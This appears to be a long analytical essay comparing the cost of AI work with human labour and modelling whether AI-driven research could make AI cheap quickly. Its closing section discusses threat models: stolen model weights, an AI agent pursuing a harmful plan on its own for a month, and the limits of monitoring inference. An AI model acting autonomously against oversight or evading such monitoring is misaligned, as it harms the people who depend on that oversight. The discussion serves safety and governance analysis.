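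Early buyers funded some technologies while they were still expensive. Satellite builders needed solar cells at almost any price. NHGRI's sequencing budget peaked at $199 million in 2002, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, and was still $60 million in 2020. Apollo had a single buyer, the US government, which stopped paying soon after it won the race to the Moon. Only two airlines, both state-owned at the time, bought Concorde. AI already has far more customers than any of these had early on, and Anthropic alone took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026. But customers spend most of that money on work that is already worth its price, so it isn't evidence that they would pay more for an AI than for a person.

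The most encouraging precedent is software. A better program can run on machines that people already own, whereas improving a solar factory means rebuilding it. *Measuring hardware overhang* tested Stockfish 8, a chess program from the 2010s, with its computation limited to match older machines. The program reached Kasparov's level with about the computing power of a 1994 desktop computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts its rating on a typical 1997 computer at about 3,000, well above Kasparov's. A home computer could therefore have beaten Kasparov before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program.

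AI developers may find similar savings, but chess also suggests a limit. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates the gain from better chess software at two to three orders of magnitude and predicts diminishing returns beyond that. This estimate is for a conventional program. A neural-network program, which is closer to today's AI models, needed about twice as much computation to reach the same rating on an old processor. If the network is too large for a machine's memory, it may not run at all. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programmers could easily tell whether a smaller program was just as good, whereas developers of a human-level AI might not notice which abilities a cheaper version had lost.

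### The technologies people forget

Any list of once-expensive technologies probably includes too many that became cheap, such as computers and genome sequencing, because few people remember inventions that stayed expensive until their makers gave up. Concorde and Apollo are exceptions because they were famous from the start.

Large datasets reduce this bias but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, petrol and cane sugar. Their tests therefore show how well forecasts work for technologies that are known to be getting cheaper. Even the original 66 came from whatever data researchers could find. Nagy and colleagues, who used a similar collection, required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. A technology that nobody could afford would rarely stay in production long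 enough to meet that requirement.

Predicting which technologies will succeed is harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthroughs and judged them poor. It suggests paying more attention to technologies such as computer chips, which improve rapidly for decades and make many other products better.

Farmer and Lafond's full list supports that advice. Only five of the 66 technologies became cheaper by 30% or more a year: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. All but sequencing are electronic hardware. None of the other 61 became cheaper by more than about 11% a year. AI runs on two of the five, and if its cost falls as fast as theirs did, a forecast based on the average technology would be much too pessimistic.

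## Who would pay for AI that costs more than people

For decades, solar cells were too expensive for most of the economy, but satellite builders bought them anyway. A few buyers might likewise pay for an AI that cost more than people as soon as it was available, while most employers kept hiring people.

If a person could do the job just as well and just as soon, nobody would pay more for AI than that person's wage, however valuable the work. If no suitable person is available, or none could finish in time, a buyer might pay anything up to the value of the result.

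### Three tasks at $1,000 an hour

Suppose an AI costs $1,000 for each hour that the same work would take an engineer, who costs $120. The cost ratio is 8.3.

A company wants a routine change to its accounting software that would take an engineer 40 hours. The engineer would cost $4,800 and the AI $40,000, so the company hires the engineer, even if the change is worth $100,000. If AI costs fall tenfold a year, the AI becomes cheaper than the engineer after 11 months. If they fall fivefold a year, that takes 16 months.

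Now suppose the 40-hour job is to repair a fault that has closed the company's online shop, which loses $5,000 in sales for every hour it is closed. Engineers working in shifts would reopen it after 40 hours, and the AI after eight. Including the lost sales, the repair costs $204,800 with engineers and $80,000 with the AI. The AI itself costs $35,200 more than the engineers but finishes 32 hours sooner, so it is worth buying whenever an hour of delay costs more than $1,100.

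But companies can often get the same speed for less money. If the repair divides neatly into five parts, five engineers working at once could also finish in eight hours, for the same $4,800 in wages. Speed justifies the AI's price only if the work is hard to divide or the company can't find enough engineers at short notice.

Some tasks are beyond any available expert, such as finding a flaw in an encryption method that specialists have already reviewed. These tasks have no cost ratio because there is no human price to compare with the AI's. The buyer has to weigh the AI's cost against the value of the result and the chance of success. If an attempt costs $200,000 and has a one-in-four chance of success, the result would have to be worth more than $800,000. The table assumes that the AI always succeeds.

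| Task | Cost with engineers | Cost with AI now | Choice now | Cost with AI after a tenfold fall | Choice then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine change | $4,800 | $40,000 | Engineer | $4,000 | AI |
| Urgent repair, including lost sales | $204,800 | $80,000 | AI | $44,000 | AI |
| Beyond available experts, worth $1 million | Not possible | $200,000 | AI | $20,000 | AI |
| Beyond available experts, worth $100,000 | Not possible | $200,000 | Neither | $20,000 | AI |

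Even the buyer in the third row might do better to wait. If the price will fall from $200,000 to $20,000 within a year, waiting saves $180,000, so paying now makes sense only if a year's delay would cost more than that. The delay might cost far more if a competitor could get the result first.

### What the large bills of 2026 paid for

Some teams already spend more on computing than on staff. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". But a team can spend more on AI than on wages even when the AI is much cheaper than people for the same work. Suppose an engineer earns $20,000 a month and runs agents that cost $30,000 a month and do the work of ten engineers. The agents cost one and a half times the engineer's pay, but only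 15% of the $200,000 that ten engineers would earn.

Catanzaro's team is also unusual because it does AI research. AI researchers need AI chips for their experiments whether or not AI does any of their own work, and Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, reports that such teams at Nvidia are short of them. The team's computing bill is therefore poor evidence of what it would cost to replace an employee with AI.

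Axios also reported, citing The Information, that Uber's chief technology officer had spent his entire 2026 AI budget by April. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, describes this as the company's budget for AI coding and adds that Uber now caps employees at $1,500 a month per tool. Spending a year's budget in four months is about three times the planned rate. Uber badly underestimated demand, but the tools may still have been worth the money. At $120 an hour, $1,500 pays for 12.5 hours of an engineer's time, so a tool used up to the cap would pay for itself if it saved about 7.5% of a working month.

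Some of the spending was clearly waste. According to CERIAS, Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in about 30 days, encouraged by internal leaderboards, and the company is now imposing caps. Amazon deleted an employee-built leaderboard that ranked developers by token use. If employees are competing to use the most tokens, the total doesn't measure how much useful work they did.

*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some heavy users run up bills of more than $150,000 a month, which would pay seven engineers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. This would pay off if the tokens raised an engineer's output by half. Huang has a financial interest in the idea because Nvidia sells the chips used to run AI.

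Other spending has paid off many times over, according to the people who did it. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece by two executives, describes a company that was quoted $60,000 by an agency for a website. Three employees who had never built a website made it in three days with AI agents, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. If their time cost $120 an hour, their nine days of combined work would add about $8,600. The total would still be less than a sixth of the agency's price, and nearly all of it would be wages.

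Cohen also describes a new rule at the consulting firm Accenture that could help separate useful spending from waste. According to an internal announcement obtained by 404 Media, since October Accenture has centrally funded only $29 a month per person for Claude and charged anything above that to projects. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000. If project managers keep approving such sums from their own budgets, they presumably think the work is worth the money. Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on access.

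The research firm Gartner expects companies' AI bills to keep rising while token prices fall, which it calls the "inference paradox". Cheaper tokens encourage companies to replace simple chatbots with agents, which use many more tokens. The headline of TechRadar's *There is no reliable, economical one-size-fits-all model on the horizon* predicts a fivefold rise in AI costs by 2028, but the fivefold figure in the article is the difference in cost between using an agentic reasoning model and using a basic chatbot.

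If the price of a token falls tenfold and a company uses 50 times as many, its bill grows fivefold. The company may have found more work worth giving to AI, or it may be wasting more tokens. Either way, the cost of any given task could have fallen. On METR's tasks, successful runs typically cost about 3% of what people would be paid for the same work, so companies with large AI bills in 2026 were probably paying mostly for AI that was cheaper than people.

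### What research results have cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had made no progress on the main question in any of them for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of finding the solutions with an early version of Astra as "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". This figure covers the tokens for all ten problems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reads it the same way, although Willison (2026) took it to be the cost of each problem. The average is therefore about $200 per problem, which is less than the cost of two hours of an engineer's time.

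Astra had no public price at the time, so OpenAI used the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Astra's tokens cost ten times as much, each solution would have cost only about $2,000. The figure doesn't include writing the papers, which people did with the model's help, or translating the proofs into Lean so that a computer could check them. More seriously, Willison notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried without success.

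*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates costs for more results. Solving a problem cost $110 on average, based on nine problems with usable data, and translating a proof into Lean cost $940, based on 49. Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain because AI companies publish little about the computation they use. For comparison, he assumes that a person would need at least 0.37 years of full-time research, the time it takes to write a typical paper. At $120 an hour, that comes to about $89,000.

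Counting the AI's failed attempts could narrow this gap a lot without closing it. If every attempt cost $110, the AI would be cheaper than a person as long as it solved more than one problem in 800. Failed attempts may cost more than successful ones, but people also spend years on problems they never solve, and the $89,000 doesn't include that time.

Other results cost much more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks on encryption methods that each cost about $100,000 at public prices. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found, in about 60 hours, an attack that halves its effective key size. The researcher supervising the work was not a specialist in that kind of cryptography.

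The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one, though still far too slow to use in practice. Claude found the method in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic estimates that they spent several hundred hours learning the field, checking the result and writing the paper. At $120 an hour, 300 hours would add $36,000 to the cost.

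Even here, Claude may not have been more expensive than people. For $100,000, Anthropic could have hired an expert at $120 an hour for about five months. An expert might have found either attack in that time, but might just as easily have found nothing. By paying for the AI, Anthropic got research in a field where its own staff lacked expertise.

### Ten thousand agents for four days

OpenAI spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for the motion of fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company heard rumours on September 1 that two of these problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all those still open. About 88 hours later, a group of around 10,000 agents had proved that the equations can break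 down.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, which would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. Binder's estimate is $2.7 million. OpenAI's executives said only that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried, more than half of them on other problems. Willison (2026) prices the total at $15 million in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

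If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total and cost only about $3 to $7 an hour each. One person would need 440 years of full-time work to work that many hours. No university could hire 10,000 mathematicians for four days, so OpenAI was paying for parallel work that people couldn't have provided at any wage.

OpenAI committed the money in stages. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the later total. The result helped OpenAI decide to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and spend millions there.

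| Result | Cost of the AI | What the same money buys at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems (OpenAI) | $2,000 in total | 17 hours |
| Attack on HAWK (Anthropic) | $100,000 | 5 months |
| Attack on weakened AES (Anthropic) | $100,000 | 5 months |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | $2.7–6.5 million | 11–27 years |

OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the $1 million prize, which would not have covered the cost. Willison thinks the company saw a chance to show off its latest model. Altman says OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could do the same. OpenAI could have waited for the price to fall, but someone else might have published first.

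The episode also shows why some buyers would pay for secrecy. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with both companies' models. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts. In a statement that Willison quotes, he says OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data but did not answer when he asked again about training. When OpenAI announced the proof, it said it had not accessed their data to solve the problem, but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

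Willison suggests that a rumour of an unpublished solution may now lead someone to spend millions to solve the problem first. A company with a valuable secret might therefore pay extra to run an AI on its own computers, where no provider could see the work. Many customers need less protection. According to Axios, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default and lets personal users opt out.

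Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, the year's most famous result, but the cost is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge didn't disclose how much computing power the proof took.

### Early buyers and the rest of the economy

AI has already transformed mathematical research. Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the past six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. But most of the solutions whose costs are known were very cheap, so this is weak evidence that an expensive AI could transform a field. It fits better with the view that change comes quickly once AI is both capable and cheap.

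For each of the expensive results, an AI company paid $100,000 or several million dollars to run its own model on work that people can't readily do. The company also got publicity and a test of the model. A hospital or an engineering firm would need to earn the money back from the result itself. Some could, for example by finding a new drug or a fault in a bridge design, but much of their daily work is more like the change in the accounting software.

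An AI can be capable of a job long before it is worth using. *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs 'Far' More Than Human Employees* (Shibu, 2026) cites a 2024 MIT study that found automation economically worthwhile in only about 23% of jobs. That study looked at visual tasks, such as inspecting products, and predates today's agents, so its percentage shouldn't be applied to office work in 2026. The same reasoning would apply to a human-level AI that cost $1,000 an hour. If 2% of a country's intellectual work were urgent or valuable enough to justify that price, people would keep doing the other 98% until the price fell.

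The effects of that 2% could spread further if it included research that everyone uses, especially research that makes AI cheaper. Otherwise, economy-wide change would probably have to wait for lower prices, and perhaps for enough chips.

Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing what they used to pay for finished work and what it costs them with AI, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. They could also report what happened after they capped AI spending. If Uber's engineers got just as much done under the cap, the extra tokens had been wasted. AI developers could disclose how much they spend on open problems that their models fail to solve. Anthropic could also publish how many customers choose its faster mode at double the price, which would show how much of the market will pay for speed.

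Across the economy, the most useful comparison would be between AI costs and employment in the same occupation. If most employers are waiting for lower prices, hiring should start to change when AI work, including review, costs less than a person's pay. If hiring changes before then, employers must be buying something besides cheap labour, such as speed.

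## Using expensive AI to make AI cheaper

AI companies have an extra reason, compared with other buyers, to pay for expensive AI, because they can use it for AI research. A discovery that cuts the cost of running models makes all their later work cheaper, including the research itself. Human-level AI could then become affordable to run at scale sooner than past price trends suggest.

### How many researchers the money buys

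Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computation to run AI researchers, and a researcher-year is 2,000 hours of work. At $500 an hour, a researcher-year costs $1 million, so the company gets 10,000. At $10,000 an hour, it gets 500. These prices are illustrative, since nobody knows what the first human-level AI will cost.

Even the expensive AI researchers might be worth paying for. If the company spends another $10 billion a year serving customers, a researcher-year that costs $20 million would pay for itself within a year by cutting that bill by 0.2%. But $20 million would also pay 83 engineers for a year at $120 an hour, so the company would choose the AI only if it couldn't hire enough good people or couldn't wait for them.

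The starting price also determines how much the AI adds to research. If the company already employs 1,000 researchers, adding 500 AI researchers increases its research workforce by half, while adding 10,000 makes it 11 times as large.

### Why ability and efficiency need each other

Adding AI researchers helps only if they can do the work. Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI includes this limit in a model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computation on those tasks. Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so an AI that writes better code for the same money counts as more efficient.

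In earlier models, having more researchers can make up for lower ability across all of research. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the number of people whose work the AI could replace, and *α* the share of tasks AI can do. The number *σ* measures how well work on one task substitutes for work on another, with zero meaning not at all. Research capacity, the amount of research the company can do, has two upper limits:

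research capacity ≤ *L* + *X*

research capacity ≤ *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

The first limit is the size of the whole workforce. The second comes from the tasks only people can do, which delay the rest no matter how many AI researchers there are. The table applies the model's full formula to the company with 1,000 human researchers, using Tadepalli's main value of 0.61 for *σ*. Capacity is measured in human researchers.

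| AI researchers | Capacity if AI can do half the tasks | Capacity if AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (at $10,000 an hour) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 (at $500 an hour) | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 |

Making AI researchers more versatile adds no capacity when there are only 500 of them, because they already have more than enough tasks to do. With 10,000, the same improvement increases capacity about two and a half times.

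### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Tadepalli asks whether AI could overcome this and keep speeding up its own progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Economists call this sustained acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

On a fixed number of chips, the AI workforce doubles only when efficiency doubles. The first condition is therefore that each doubling of all the research done so far must more than double efficiency:

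efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research > 1

The second condition is that each doubling of research also more than doubles the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI work over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. On the model's logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling the total amount of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

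Capability is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than bigger training runs. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

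That estimate is less secure than it looks. The 60% comes from only the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. The method also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, but GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt.

### Why the forecast depends on efficiency

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of them. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly old.

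Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. The acceleration happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The estimate of 1.07 is an average of measurements that differ widely. Half the weight is on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of how quickly algorithms are reducing the cost of inference. Used alone, that estimate would give returns of 1.36. The other half is on three studies of training. One counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and finds that they raised efficiency 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, returns would be about 0.1.

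These differences greatly change how much research it would take to make AI affordable. With returns of 1.07, making AI a hundred times as efficient requires total research, past and future, to reach 74 times what people have done so far. That multiple falls to about six with returns of 2.52 and rises to about 28,000 with returns of 0.45.

### How a high price slows its own fall

A company can lower the cost of its AI sooner if the AI does enough extra research, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. But the more expensive the AI is at first, the less research it can do.

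For the earlier example of a company with 1,000 human researchers, the table shows how long the AI's price would take to fall to $100 an hour, slightly less than the engineer's $120. The assumptions are that the number of human researchers grows 2.4-fold a year, efficiency rises in proportion to all the research done so far, AI can do every research task, nobody duplicates anyone else's work, and chips don't improve.

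| Starting price | With human researchers only | With $10 billion a year of AI researchers as well |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 an hour | 5.4 years | 4.6 years |
| $500 an hour | 1.9 years | 2 months |

At $10,000 an hour, the AI shortens the wait by only about nine months, because it is too expensive to do much of the research until late in the period. At $500 an hour, it does most of the research from the first day. Two months is unrealistically short because it leaves no time to run experiments or put discoveries to use, but the contrast doesn't depend on the exact numbers. AI research can quickly eliminate a moderate excess over human cost, but if the AI starts out extremely expensive, most of the reduction has to come from people, better chips and competition.

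### An earlier model

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a simpler model, in which AI has already automated all AI research. With no human bottlenecks left, the only remaining condition is that returns to software research exceed one. They estimate those returns at between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists several other estimates, whose central values range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

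Some critics think such estimates are too high because many algorithms help more as training runs get bigger. During an intelligence explosion, the number of chips would hardly grow, so these algorithms would help less than they have in the past. Davidson (2026) accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with one from a few months earlier, so training runs don't grow much between the two.

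Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. In the example, a measured gain of about 3.3-fold falls to 2.5-fold when the training run stays the same size. A correction of that size would matter little if returns were 3, but it would lower returns of 1.07 to about 0.8. It would apply only partly to Tadepalli's estimate, which gives half its weight to inference.

### Whether experiments hold research back

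Tadepalli's model includes the computation needed to run AIs that do research but leaves out the computation needed for their experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and ten times as many researchers can't test ten times as many ideas on the same chips. Running AI researchers would make this bottleneck worse by using chips that could have run experiments.

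Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace computation in AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if researchers can't replace computation at all and above one if they can replace it fairly easily. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research computation, but −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The first result suggests that a large number of AI researchers could keep progress accelerating, while the second suggests that they would soon run out of experiments to learn from.

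A compromise appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment computation)^0.45

If the amount of computation available for experiments stays the same, adding 500 AI researchers to the company's 1,000 people makes progress 1.25 times as fast, instead of 1.5 times. Adding 10,000 makes it 3.7 times as fast, instead of 11.

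The bottleneck may be weaker for two reasons. First, better researchers waste fewer experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5 matched the best experts with less than half as much computing time. Second, much of the work on reducing inference costs doesn't need a large training run. A programmer who makes an existing model run faster can test the change on a few chips and check that the answers are the same. But training a smaller model to replace a large one takes much more computation.

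On the other hand, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost in most of METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, even though the model was small. Those runs would have been only a little cheaper if the AI researcher's own time had cost nothing.

Tadepalli's model also can't represent AI becoming much better than any person at choosing research directions, except as higher efficiency on a task AI can already do. Nor does it cover what happens after full automation, because it assumes that some tasks always remain for people. These two omissions probably bias the 49% downward, whereas the experiment bottleneck biases it upward.

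### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave a METR team access to internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

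Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

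The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it, but Tadepalli points to the computation used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Accounting for those extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, measured in logarithms, it made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. If it is responsible for half, it made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

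*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread of comments, has a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so the company may have benefited later from the same kind of training. Epoch AI also found that three of its four measures of ability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. This explanation fits the public data, but METR also saw evidence that isn't public.

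Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise still implies that AI has more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling research labour without adding experiments makes progress about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Large gains in coding could therefore produce much smaller gains in Anthropic's overall progress.

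METR's findings led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts sharply in November. They calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They had barely changed their forecasts in August, so the November update depends heavily on one partly redacted study of one company.

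### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second piece of evidence came later that month, when Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pre-training alone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

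*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Reducing loss by that much would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and six months at the new one.

AI assistance is only one possible cause of the fast rate. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI's Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, the fast rate will last only until OpenAI has caught up.

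The acceleration may also be smaller than the chart suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. The record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan points out that loss leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning.

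### Better models or cheaper ones

Neither METR's study nor OpenAI's record shows that AI is getting cheaper more quickly. Both measure how good the best models are, and a better model may also cost more to run. A new model that had the same loss as an old one but cost a tenth as much to run would be evidence of greater efficiency, but a falling loss alone is not.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This might explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indexes of ability did not. If the newer models know more but gain less from long reasoning, they could match older models with fewer tokens without a much higher peak performance. That would make existing abilities cheaper, but nobody has yet shown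 that this is happening.

The main data on efficiency, Gundlach and colleagues' prices, run from April 2024 to November 2025. This is almost exactly the period METR uses as its baseline, before the acceleration, so the data can't show whether AI has since sped up the fall in costs. Faster progress alone wouldn't prove that efficiency returns are above one, because AI has also increased the amount of research, and researchers would need to measure both.

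If AI sped up work on efficiency as much as METR thinks it has sped up progress in ability, the affordability gap would close much sooner. Suppose that better algorithms cut costs threefold a year and better chips cut them another 1.4-fold. An AI that starts at a hundred times a person's cost would then match it in 3.2 years. If algorithmic progress were 1.7 times as fast, this would take 2.1 years, and at the lower estimate of 1.4 times, about 2.5 years.

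If progress in ability speeds up but costs don't fall any faster, each new ability still takes 3.2 years to become affordable. The best models improve more during that time, so affordable AI falls further behind them.

A company can influence which of these happens by choosing what its AI researchers work on. If the researchers are expensive to run, it has a strong reason to have them work on efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, a company with 500 AI researchers at $10,000 an hour would gain nothing from raising the share of tasks they can do from 50% to 90%, but doubling their efficiency would give it the work of another 500 for the same spending on computation.

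## Whether a costly period would give time for safety work and governance

Suppose the first human-level AI costs $12,000 to do an hour of an engineer's work, a hundred times the engineer's pay. Most employers would keep hiring people until the price fell a hundredfold, which would take two years if it fell tenfold each year, or nine years at the slowest measured rate. Some writers on AI safety see this delay as an opportunity for researchers to study the system and for governments to prepare before it spreads through the economy. But the AI would already be in use during those years, most likely inside the company that built it.

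### Fewer copies and less to gain from theft

Human-level AI is dangerous partly because many copies of it could run at once. In Karnofsky's example, the chips that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. *Scaling inference* (Ryan Kidd, 2025) finds this much less plausible if the first systems cost as much to run as o3-preview did. Kidd guesses that the best models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected, and considers the shift to inference scaling weakly positive for safety.

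Dividing 300 million copies by 1,000 leaves 300,000, which is too few to replace a large country's workforce but would give a company with 1,000 human researchers 300 AI researchers for each of them. Alternatively, Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a hundredfold increase in inference might leave the number of copies unchanged and make each one a hundred times slower. Amodei estimates that AI works 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so this slowdown would reduce it to human speed or below.

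A high running cost also makes theft less rewarding. Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run it. At $12,000 an hour, running 1,000 stolen copies for a 2,000-hour working year would cost $24 billion. Ord makes an exception for thieves who need only a few tasks done, such as getting information about biological weapons. One copy could do 2,000 hours of work for $24 million, which many governments could afford. Kidd adds that models relying on long reasoning may be smaller and therefore easier to steal.

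Other groups might be able to get human-level AI without stealing it. AISI found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If human-level AI followed the same pattern, anyone could download an equivalent within a year of the first model's release, and only the cost of running it would limit its use.

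Frequent failure might also provide some protection. An AI agent carrying out a harmful plan on its own for a month would need someone to pay for its computation, and most such plans would fail. With a 16-hour time horizon, the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives a 160-hour plan about a 6% chance of success. But if horizons keep doubling every 131 days, that chance would reach 50% in about 14 months. Frequent failure also does little to stop a person who misuses an agent and checks its work in stages.

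### Whether anyone would notice heavy use

Running thousands of copies of an expensive model takes a lot of chips, and the companies that rent out chips know who their customers are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals to make these companies verify customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do. It also assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But that assessment assumes that whoever runs the model cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state.

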